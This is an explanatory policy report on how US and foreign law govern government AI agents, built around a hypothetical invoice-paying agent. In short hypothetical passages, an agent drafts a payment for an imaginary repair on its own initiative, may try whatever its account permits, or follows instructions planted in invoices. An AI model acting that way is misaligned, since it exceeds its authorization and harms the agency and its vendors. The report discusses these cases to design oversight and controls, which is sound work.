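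The guidance makes sense for chatbots, because if every abandoned question were a record, agencies would have to preserve an enormous amount of material that nobody needs. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) cites an official's figure of more than 3.4 million users under the government's discounted AI deals in May.

It is harder to apply to an agent. The five common uses in the guidance all involve answering questions, summarizing, drafting, transcribing or revising, and the AI doesn't act on another system in any of them. The rules would probably apply to the invoice agent as follows.

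| Material | Probably a federal record? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invoice, draft payment and approval | Yes | The agency used them to spend money |
| Standing instructions that staff wrote for the agent | Yes | They resemble code written by or for the agency |
| The agent's note recommending payment | Yes, once an employee relies on it | It contributed to a decision |
| Step-by-step log that nobody has opened | Unclear | Keeping an audit trail isn't enough to make it a record |
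| The same log after an auditor copies it for an investigation | Yes | The agency captured it and used it |
| The vendor's own copy of prompts and replies | Probably not, until the agency downloads and uses it | The agency may not have "received" it |
| The commercial model | No | The agency neither created it nor significantly modified it |

The most important case is a log that no one has opened. Under the guidance, an audit trail of employees' actions becomes a record if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation. But the agency may have no reason to investigate the false printer invoice until the log is gone. In that case, the log would never have become a record, and deleting it after a year would not have broken any records law.

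A stricter reading fits the act better when an agent takes actions. The act requires agencies to adequately document their decisions and "essential transactions," and under the Archives' guidance, agencies' policies should protect the government's financial rights and allow scrutiny by Congress. If the agent releases a payment by itself, no employee has written down a reason, and the step-by-step log may be the only account of how the agency came to spend the money. The agency has then used the log's contents in its business even if nobody has read them.

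The agent's working notes could also be lost, because the guidance allows an agency to destroy an "intermediary" record, one used to create a later record, once the later one exists. An agency could treat everything before the draft payment as intermediary and delete it the same evening. But the schedule itself lets an agency keep such material for as long as business use requires. The payments office could avoid the question by declaring the agent's log part of the payment file, so that both are kept for six years.

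Some agencies have been stricter. An Army memorandum, reposted as *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (U.S. Army, 2025), instructed system owners to retain all user interactions with AI, including prompts and generated content, as official records. The memorandum predates the Archives' guidance by a year. The Archives leaves each agency mainly responsible for deciding what is a record, so an agency may keep more.

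The security rules and the records rules also treat vendors differently. OMB's memorandum can cover a log on a vendor's server, because the vendor runs the system for the agency, even if the log is not a federal record. A 2021 executive order, printed in the U.S. Code's *Information Security* (2022), directed officials to draft contract terms requiring IT vendors to preserve and share data about security incidents. The payments office should include such a term in its contract and ask for the log in a format it can read.

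### What privacy law limits

The Privacy Act of 1974, by contrast, allows an agency to keep only information about a person that is "relevant and necessary" to a purpose the law gives the agency. The act protects citizens and permanent residents, including disability claimants, but not businesses such as a printer company. It mainly covers files that an agency searches by name or another personal identifier.

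If a disability benefits agent logged everything it read, its log would become a second copy of thousands of medical files. Security staff might be able to read that copy, and CISA and the FBI can request logs after a suspected break-in. OMB's memorandum directs both agencies to respect legal limits on access. A control in NIST's privacy baseline also calls for limiting personal information in audit entries.

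An agency can largely meet both needs by logging a reference to each document and its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If someone later alters the document, its hash will no longer match the one in the log. The medical file stays in one protected place, and an investigator with permission can still confirm exactly what the agent read. This works only if the agency keeps the original for as long as the log, because nobody can rebuild a document from its hash.

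### When a mistake becomes an incident

Under the U.S. Code (2020), an event is an incident if it actually or imminently jeopardizes, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system. An event is also an incident if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies. Neither definition requires a human attacker, so an agent that breaks a security policy on its own initiative can cause an incident.

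The procedure comes from *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (Young, 2025), which the then director of OMB signed in January 2025. As of July 2026, OMB had listed no newer annual guidance. Agencies report incidents to CISA under its guidelines, which have set a deadline of one hour after the agency's main security team identifies the incident. Agencies must also report any event that they have investigated for 72 hours without finding its cause or nature. The 72-hour rule matters for AI agents because the payments office may not know for days whether a wrong payment came from an attack or an ordinary mistake.

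Further deadlines apply to a "major" incident, which is one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety.

| When | Whom the agency tells | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agency determines that an incident is major | CISA and OMB | 1 hour |
| It has a reasonable basis to conclude that a major incident occurred | Congress and the inspector general | 7 days |
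| It discovers a major breach of personal information | Congress, with details of how it happened and how many people it affected | 30 days |

The seven days start when the agency concludes that an incident was major, so an agency that takes two months to decide about a theft can still tell Congress on time. The reason for this is that a report written on the first day might be mostly wrong, but the rule also rewards a slow investigation.

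OMB requires agencies to determine whether an incident is major when it involves personal information about 100,000 or more people. It sets no similar threshold for money. The doctored $4,200 invoice would almost certainly not be major, and even a theft of $504,000 probably would not be unless it seriously damaged public confidence. The agency would report a non-major incident to CISA but might choose never to tell Congress.

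### Misusing access that someone properly gave

Suppose nobody attacked the invoice agent, but it still drafted a payment for an imaginary repair from its own account and within its $5,000 limit. Young's memorandum defines "unauthorized modification" as changing information without authorization or "in excess of authorized access". Its definitions for deleting and removing data also include "in excess of authorized access". Its definition of "unauthorized access" covers only access gained without permission.

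The Supreme Court has interpreted almost the same words in a criminal law on computer misuse. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to obtain that information from the database, whatever his motive. By that reasoning, the invoice agent did not exceed its access either, because its account was allowed to create drafts.

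But *Van Buren* concerned a criminal law, which courts have good reason to read narrowly, while FISMA only requires an agency to report and repair a problem. An agency can also give an account the technical ability to act without giving anyone lawful authority to pay for work that never happened. On that reading, the false draft jeopardized the integrity of the agency's information "without lawful authority".

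The second definition of an incident gives a more certain answer, because it covers misuse of valid access that breaks a policy. Acceptable use policies usually address employees, so the payments office should write one for the agent. It could allow the agent to draft payments only for recorded work and to use only bank accounts in the vendor register, and forbid it to follow instructions in invoices. Drafting a payment for the imaginary repair would then be a reportable incident, and nobody would need to argue about the word "authorized". The policy should exclude harmless slips, such as misspelled vendor names, because the office would otherwise have to report each one.

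### Who can enforce the rules

An agency that ignores all this faces several overseers with quite different powers.

| Body | What it can do | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspector general | Evaluate the security program every year, investigate and demand documents | Cannot order the agency to fix anything |
| GAO | Audit agencies, recommend changes and report to Congress | Cannot compel an agency to accept its advice |
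| OMB | Set policy and influence or restrict IT spending | Depends on the president's priorities |
| CISA | Carry out binding directives issued under FISMA | Cannot fine an agency, and does not cover most military and intelligence systems |
| Congress | Hold hearings, issue subpoenas, cut funds and change the law | Usually learns of problems afterwards |
| Courts | Block an unlawful action or award damages | Need a case under a law that lets someone sue |

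CISA's directives come closest to a direct order. The U.S. Code defines one as a "compulsory direction" to protect federal systems against a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk. In 2017, the government used one to make agencies remove software from the Russian company Kaspersky. A directive could similarly make agencies disconnect an unsafe AI agent. In the latest example, on June 10, 2026, CISA ordered civilian agencies to repair security flaws on timelines that depend on risk (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). It is uncertain whether CISA can follow up, because it is rebuilding after staffing cuts and plans a yearlong review of its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

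OMB's budget power works slowly. According to Young's memorandum, inspectors general used to publish their annual findings in October, and an agency might wait two years or more for funds to fix the problems. OMB moved the deadline to the summer so the findings could influence the president's next budget. An unsafe agent needs attention within hours, so this power is better suited to making an agency replace an old logging system.

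Inspectors general have the most regular role, because the U.S. Congress requires them to evaluate each agency every year and test a representative subset of its systems. The invoice agent might not be in that subset for years. Evaluators rate the agency's information security program on a five-level scale, and CISA's *FY 2025 IG FISMA Metrics Evaluation Guide* (2025) explains that OMB considers Level 4, "managed and measurable", or above to be effective. An agency that consistently follows its written policies can still fall short, because Level 4 also requires it to measure whether they work.

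### What recent evaluations found

The Small Business Administration fell below that level for fiscal year 2025. Its inspector general's report, *Fiscal Year 2025 Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA)*, found that the agency had defined policies but not consistently implemented them. Treasury OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Evaluation Report* (2026) gave the Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council an effective rating for the year to March 2026. The council is a tiny agency that coordinates environmental projects, so its rating is a poor guide to how a large department would perform.

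For fiscal year 2023, OMB counted 32,211 security incidents across the federal government, 11 of them major. In December 2023, GAO found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the old memorandum's deadline for advanced logging, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). By May 2024, agencies had not carried out 567 of the 1,610 cybersecurity recommendations GAO had made in public reports since 2010.

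The number of incidents is hard to interpret, because an agency with better logs will find more of them. The missed logging deadlines are more troubling for the use of AI agents, because an agency that could not meet the requirements for ordinary servers will probably also struggle to log prompts, model versions and tool calls. OMB's new deadlines are easier to meet partly because OMB now requires less.

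### Whether individuals can sue

FISMA gives individuals no right to sue. *Cobell v. Kempthorne* (2006) arose from a dispute over the Interior Department's management of money held for Native Americans. A trial judge had ordered the department to disconnect insecure computers from the internet, and the D.C. Circuit reversed the order. The appeals court noted that the 2002 version of FISMA gave roles to OMB, the Commerce Department, GAO and Congress but not to the courts, and doubted whether judges could ever review an agency's security choices under the act. The 2014 act did not add a role for courts.

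People use other laws instead, such as the Privacy Act, which allows a claim for damages if an agency intentionally or willfully violates the Act and the person suffers actual harm. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court limited that harm to financial loss, so distress alone over leaked medical records is not enough.

A FISMA evaluation can still help win such a case. Hackers stole data on about 22 million people from OPM in breaches discovered in 2015. OPM's inspector general had warned for years about its weak security and had recommended that it consider shutting down systems that lacked a valid authorization. In 2019, the D.C. Circuit let a Privacy Act suit proceed, partly because those warnings made it plausible that OPM's failure was willful. The government and OPM's contractor settled in 2022 for $63 million. An agency that keeps running an AI agent after its inspector general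 has called the agent unsafe could face the same argument.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can block or set aside an agency's action but cannot award damages. A person can request an AI agent's log under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency may withhold parts of it and can't release what it has already deleted.

The printer company has the simplest claim. If the agent sent the company's payment to a thief, the company can still demand the money under its contract. In *Aspen Consulting v. Secretary of the Army* (2022), a federal appeals court held that the Army had breached a contract by paying into an account other than the one the contractor had registered. The government could therefore have to pay for the same repair twice.

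### The 2025 dispute over Treasury's payment systems

In early 2025, a dispute over quick access to Treasury's payment systems tested these arrangements. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office that President Trump created that January and that Elon Musk was widely seen as leading, sent a team to Treasury to get access to the systems the Bureau of the Fiscal Service uses to pay out more than $5 trillion a year. David Lebryk, Treasury's most senior career official, resisted and left. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent approved the access, and Treasury told Congress on February 4 that it would be read-only.

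Joseph Gioeli, a deputy commissioner at the bureau, told a court in a sworn declaration that on February 6 staff discovered a mistake in the account of one team member, Marko Elez. The day before, someone had given the account permission to change data in the Secure Payment System, which agencies use to submit and certify payments. Staff corrected the setting. A preliminary review of the logs indicated that Elez had not changed anything and had opened the system only in a supervised session. He resigned on February 6 over unrelated social media posts. In March, the bureau disclosed that he had also broken its policy by emailing an unencrypted spreadsheet containing personal information to two officials at another agency.

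Security staff and their logs worked fairly well here. The bureau found the wrong setting within about a day and had evidence of what Elez had done with it. FISMA's chain of responsibility was a much weaker check, because it leads to the agency head, the secretary, who had approved the access. Under OMB's definition, it is hard to call access "unauthorized" when the secretary has permitted it, even if the system holds data on far more than 100,000 people. The mistaken permission to change data and the email are easier to classify as incidents, since the permission departed from what the secretary had approved and the email broke a written policy.

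The Treasury inspector general's office started an audit in February 2025, but an audit takes months. Inspectors general were also in a weak position, because the president had fired about 17 of them in late January without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the firings were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

Courts acted fastest. Nineteen states sued, and on February 8 a judge in New York temporarily blocked the team's access. Two weeks later, another judge, Jeannette Vargas, issued a longer injunction under the Administrative Procedure Act, finding that Treasury had probably acted arbitrarily by rushing the process without adequately considering the risks. In April and May, she let team members return once Treasury had arranged training and vetting. But courts disagreed about such cases. A judge in Washington refused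 a similar request in March, and in August a federal appeals court overturned an injunction that had covered Treasury and two other agencies.

The government also had strong arguments for giving the team some access. A secretary is legally responsible for the department, is entitled to choose advisers, and may have good reasons to look for improper payments. Outsiders can mistake an ordinary change of staff for a security failure. But these arguments don't explain why access had to start before anyone had finished the training and checks.

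The same pressure could affect the invoice agent. A secretary who wanted it to release payments by Monday could order the payments office to hurry. The authorizing official could refuse to sign, but the secretary could assign the decision to someone else. The agency's inspector general might examine the result a year later, and a vendor could sue only after losing money.

The mistake in the permissions on Elez's account would also be more dangerous with an agent. Elez apparently did not know that he could change data, but an agent may try whatever its account allows. An agent that handles 2,000 payments a day could release all of them before staff noticed the wrong setting the next morning. The financial system could compare the account's actual permissions with the approved list every few minutes and suspend the account if they differed.

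## How other governments set the limits

An American agency has to piece together the invoice agent's limits from security law, payment law and OMB memoranda, most of which never mention agents. Canada, Australia and Singapore each published guidance in 2026 that mentions them. The European Union and the United Kingdom rely mainly on laws about automated decisions that affect people.

| | What triggers the rule | Who approves | What software should not do alone | Who answers for harm |
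| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | Making or supporting a decision that affects someone's rights or interests | Depends on the impact, up to a cabinet committee | Make the final decision where the impact is high | A senior official in charge of the program |
| European Union | A use on the high-risk list, or a solely automated decision about a person | The developer declares that the system complies, and the public body assesses its effects on rights | Make a significant decision about a person, with exceptions | The public body |
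| United Kingdom | A significant automated decision about a person | The department | Make such a decision from sensitive data, with exceptions | The department |
| Australia | An agency's use of an AI agent | The agency | Act with nobody supervising | A person assigned to the agent |
| Singapore | Any organization's use of an AI agent | The organization | Take high-stakes or irreversible actions | The organization, with duties divided among its staff |
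| United States | Any information system, with extra rules for high-impact AI | The authorizing official | Certify a payment | The agency head for security, the certifying officer for a payment |

The Australian and Singaporean rows describe guidance, so an agency that ignores it has not necessarily broken a law.

### Canada's scale of impact

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is mandatory for about 97 institutions and has applied to new systems since April 2020. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that oversees government administration. The directive covers any system that makes or supports an "administrative decision", meaning one that affects a client's legal rights, privileges or interests.

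Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has a much broader scope than OMB's test for high-impact AI. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes scripted bots, small pilots with real clients, and tools that only summarize a file for an official. OMB's M-25-21 excludes scripted bots and lets a chief AI officer exempt pilots. OPM's argument about independent review would not help a Canadian department, because the guide covers résumé screening even if an officer makes the final choice. However, the directive excludes the tax agency, the armed forces and national security systems.

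It is less clear whether the directive would cover the invoice agent. Clients can be businesses, and the guide counts estimating the probability of fraud in a transaction as a covered activity. But the directive doesn't cover calculating a cost from published prices, and a department's lawyers could argue that paying a bill is a commercial act, not an administrative decision. Because the agent has to judge whether the printer company's invoice is genuine, a cautious department would probably comply.

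The department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results before it uses the system. The impact level then determines the department's duties. The main duties below come from the directive's 2023 text, and the number of reviewers comes from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

| Level | Likely effects | Outside experts | Human role | Approval to operate |
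| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Little or none, and brief | None | None required | None |
| II | Moderate and probably reversible | At least one | None required | None |
| III | High and hard to reverse | At least one | Makes the final decision | Deputy head, the department's top civil servant |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | At least two | Makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

Amendments to Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect on June 24, 2025. A consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve systems at Levels I and II as well. It also proposed that departments record each time a person overrides the system, which would help show whether human review works.

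### Scoring the invoice agent

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Another 41 questions about safeguards are worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points can deduct 15% from its risk score:

Score = risk points ÷ 169, or 0.85 × risk points ÷ 169 with strong safeguards

A score of up to 25% means Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. The last column below is a guess at how the invoice agent might score.

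| Risk area | Maximum | Invoice agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 22 | 8 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 8 | 3 |
| Impact | 52 | 9 |
| Data | 55 | 18 |
| **Total** | **169** | **57** |

The agent scores 34%, or 29% with the deduction for strong safeguards, so it would be at Level II either way. It would have to score 42 points or fewer to reach Level I without the deduction.

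Like the American security categories, the score would barely distinguish between the three versions of the agent. The questionnaire also focuses on harm to clients and communities, whereas a doctored invoice mainly harms the government. At Level II, the directive would let the agent release payments with nobody checking them.

### Canada's advice on agents

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, from May 2026, is stricter on this point. It recommends a human check before an agent takes an action that changes a system, such as approving or spending, unless the likely impact is demonstrably low and staff can trivially reverse the action. Staff could not trivially reverse a payment to a thief. The guide is only advice, but Canada's Financial Administration Act also requires an authorized person to certify that a supplier has done the work before the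 government pays. In the Canadian government, the invoice agent could therefore prepare payments but probably could not release them by itself.

The guide adds two principles for agents. Bounded autonomy means explicit limits on an agent's data, tools and permissions, with a label such as "draft only" that users can see. Recoverability means that staff can pause the agent and restore a safe state, and that the agent cannot alter its own logs.

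In one of the guide's examples, a help-desk agent is supposed only to draft replies and route requests, but some of those steps automatically close the case in the ticketing software. During a busy period, the agent closes cases for people who still need help. The limit fails because the agency bundled permission to close cases with permission to do the agent's intended work. A "payments clerk" role can bundle permissions in the same way.

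Under the guide, if a clerk delegates invoices to an agent and then changes jobs, the department should pause, reassign or deactivate the agent unless someone else explicitly takes it over. Departments should also plan how many people they will need for human oversight and how to deal with reviewers' fatigue. An agency with three reviewers for 2,000 payments a day would have to address this problem before launch.

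The guide recommends that logs record the type of information an agent passes to a tool, and the actual values only when oversight, security or program integrity requires them. This advice suits payments less well. An investigator tracing a stolen payment needs the actual account number, so a payments office should use the exception.

### Whether Canadian departments comply

There is little evidence of compliance with the directive. The 2024 draft proposed that departments send the Treasury Board's staff an approved summary of how each system meets the directive before they use the system, which suggests that the staff lacked a reliable way to check compliance. Systems acquired before the 2025 amendments had until June 24, 2026, to comply, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*.

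Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analyzed the entries for all 409 systems, from 42 departments and agencies, and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The entries described what the software could do but included little about the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that its operators needed, so a reader might not learn how much staff relied on a system. The researchers studied only the register, so their findings do not show how well departments oversee their AI in practice.

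The Government of Canada called this register an early version. It compiled the register from existing sources, such as published impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions, according to *Progress on AI in government*. Some of the gaps may therefore exist because departments wrote those sources for other purposes and left information out.

### The European Union's list of high-risk uses

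The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI mainly by use. Its high-risk list includes deciding who qualifies for public benefits and many uses in policing, migration and hiring. Paying a supplier is not on the list, so the high-risk duties would not apply to the invoice agent, however much money it could send. A listed system can also be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people.

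A public body that used an agent to assess disability claims would have to:

- assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using it
- register the use in an EU database
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell claimants about the system, and explain its role in a decision on request

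M-25-21 imposes some of the same requirements, but a chief AI officer can waive them and OMB can replace the memorandum, whereas a European public body cannot exempt itself from the act.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in spring 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for the uses on the list. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to bring older high-risk systems into compliance. So there is no evidence yet of compliance with the high-risk duties. The act's bans, including one on certain kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025.

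Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A contract, a law with suitable safeguards or the person's explicit consent can justify an exception. The rule protects only people, so it would help a disability claimant but not an incorporated printer company.

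In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this rule harder to avoid. The German company SCHUFA calculated credit scores that banks used to decide on loans. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. An agency that has an official sign whatever its agent recommends would face a similar argument in Europe. American agencies have more room to argue that AI was not the principal basis for a decision, though OPM warns them against merely repeating the AI's conclusions.

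European regulators can also fine public bodies where national law allows it. The Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawful data processing in the childcare benefits scandal, and €3.7 million in 2022 over a fraud blacklist. The AI Act leaves each country to decide whether to fine its own public bodies. No American regulator can fine an agency for breaking FISMA. People can claim compensation under the GDPR for distress as well as financial loss, while the Privacy Act covers only financial loss.

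### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the rules on automated decisions, as the Canadian law firm Fasken (2025) noted. Since February 2026, organizations have generally been able to automate significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and have a person intervene on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health records. A UK agency could therefore automate a decision about a parking permit more easily than one about a disability claim.

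The UK government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, gives departments ten principles, including meaningful human control at the right stages. Both the playbook and the May 2026 joint advice on agents, which the National Cyber Security Centre signed, are guidance. A department that followed neither would still have to comply with data protection law, and its most senior civil servant would still answer to Parliament for its spending.

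UK government policy requires central government departments to follow a transparency standard for algorithms, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records as of January 2025. A mandatory rule may therefore produce little more information than a voluntary one if it is not effectively enforced.

### Robodebt

Australia learned about automated decisions from a scheme that used no modern AI. From 2015 to 2019, its welfare agency compared benefit records with tax records to find people it might have overpaid. The software spread each person's annual income evenly across 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on actual earnings in each fortnight. Michigan's unemployment software had a similar flaw.

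Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the software would calculate an overpayment of 0.5 × (A$500 − A$150) = A$175 for each fortnight on benefits. Over 13 fortnights, this person would appear to owe A$2,275, despite earning nothing while on benefits.

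Employees had used averaging before, but they had usually also looked for better evidence. Under the new scheme, which the public called Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

The law required the government to establish each debt, but an average did not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The government conceded this in November 2019, in a case that Deanna Amato had brought. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money, canceled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in a settlement. In September 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

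In July 2023 a Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that the plan would need a change in the law, and that the minister responsible, Scott Morrison, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects the finding against him. A separate inquiry in 2024 found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times in total.

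A tribunal had started rejecting these debts in 2017, but it did not publish the decisions, and the agency neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The right to appeal therefore did little for the hundreds of thousands of people who never used it. The same could happen with an AI agent if an agency corrected only the errors that people challenged and left the agent running.

Several legal changes followed. In 2024, Australia replaced its main administrative tribunal and revived a council that looks for systemic problems in government decisions. From December 10, 2026, organizations covered by the Privacy Act, including most federal agencies, must state in their privacy policies which significant decisions they substantially automate using personal information. In November 2024, the government began consulting on a general legal framework for automated decisions, which the Royal Commission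 had also recommended.

Australia already has laws that let computers make decisions. Its social security law allows the head of the department to arrange for a program to do so, and the program's decisions count as the department head's own. This settles whether software's output can be an official's decision, which American law leaves open. But authority to use a program does not make its calculations lawful, as Robodebt showed. In a 2018 case where no such law applied, an Australian court held that a computer-generated letter about a tax debt was not a decision, because no official had reached a conclusion.

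### Australia's standard for agents

On June 4, 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which advises the government on technology, announced rules for AI agents. It calls these rules, the *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, best practice guidance but also expects agencies to apply them. Each criterion is labeled "must" or "should". An agency would find it hard to ignore a "must", although the addendum gives citizens no right to sue.

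Australian agencies must make a person accountable for what an agent does, even when the agent makes decisions on its own over several steps. They must also have people either approve the agent's work as it goes or watch and intervene when needed. Under the second option, the invoice agent could release payments while a person supervised. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, agencies must not take an agent beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed that its data are good and secure enough for its level of independence. The annual income figures used in Robodebt would have failed a serious check of this kind.

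The addendum's requirement to explain an agent's decisions is weaker than it looks. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests recording the model's written reasoning as one way to meet it, including by prompting the model to "think step-by-step". That reasoning can be incomplete, so an agency would still need the log of the agent's tool calls.

Australian agencies have at least published statements about their use of AI, as government policy requires. Researchers at the Australian National University track these statements. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Artificial intelligence transparency statement* changed six times between November 2025 and May 2026. Frequent updates are a good sign, but the statements do not show that an agency supervises its agents properly.

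### Singapore's limits set in advance

Singapore launched a governance framework for AI agents on January 22, 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for enterprises. The government revised the framework on May 20, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

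The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) summarizes the framework's four parts as assessing and bounding risks upfront, making humans meaningfully accountable, implementing technical controls, and enabling end-user responsibility. Unlike the Canadian directive and the EU's list, the framework applies even if an agent makes no decision about anyone's rights. To follow it, the payments office would choose the agent's tools, data and permissions before building it, then identify the points where a person must approve the agent's actions. The office would also divide responsibility among managers, developers, security staff and users, and agree with the vendor on what each side must do.

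That division addresses a problem that Rystrøm and colleagues identify in research on public administration: whether the official who relied on a system, the agency that deployed it or the vendor that built it should answer for harm. A written division of duties cannot decide a lawsuit, but it can keep each party from assuming that another was watching the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes going further by registering every agent to a legally responsible person or organization. A sub-agent could receive only part of its parent's authority, and the same person or organization would remain responsible after the sub-agent ceased to exist. The proposal does not settle how governments should regulate the companies that would run the registration system.

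Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Organizations don't have to report whether they comply, so there is little evidence of how many do. Singapore's public agencies are exempt from the country's main privacy law, but a 2018 act makes it a crime for officials to misuse government data.

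### Where American law is stricter

The EU's high-risk list would not cover the invoice agent, and Canada's directive might not, but FISMA would cover it from the start. American law protects the government's own information and money even when no citizen's rights are at stake. Canada and Australia also require officials to authorize systems for security, but mainly through government policy, while FISMA is a statute.

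The certifying officer's personal liability is also unusual. France had a similar rule for its public accountants until 2023, when it switched to fines for serious misconduct. The American rule gives one person a strong reason to ask how the invoice agent works before signing for its payments. It doesn't protect a disability claimant whom an agent wrongly turns down, because no official is personally liable for a benefit the government failed to pay. That claimant would have clearer protection in Canada, where a person must make the final decision if the system is at Level III or IV.
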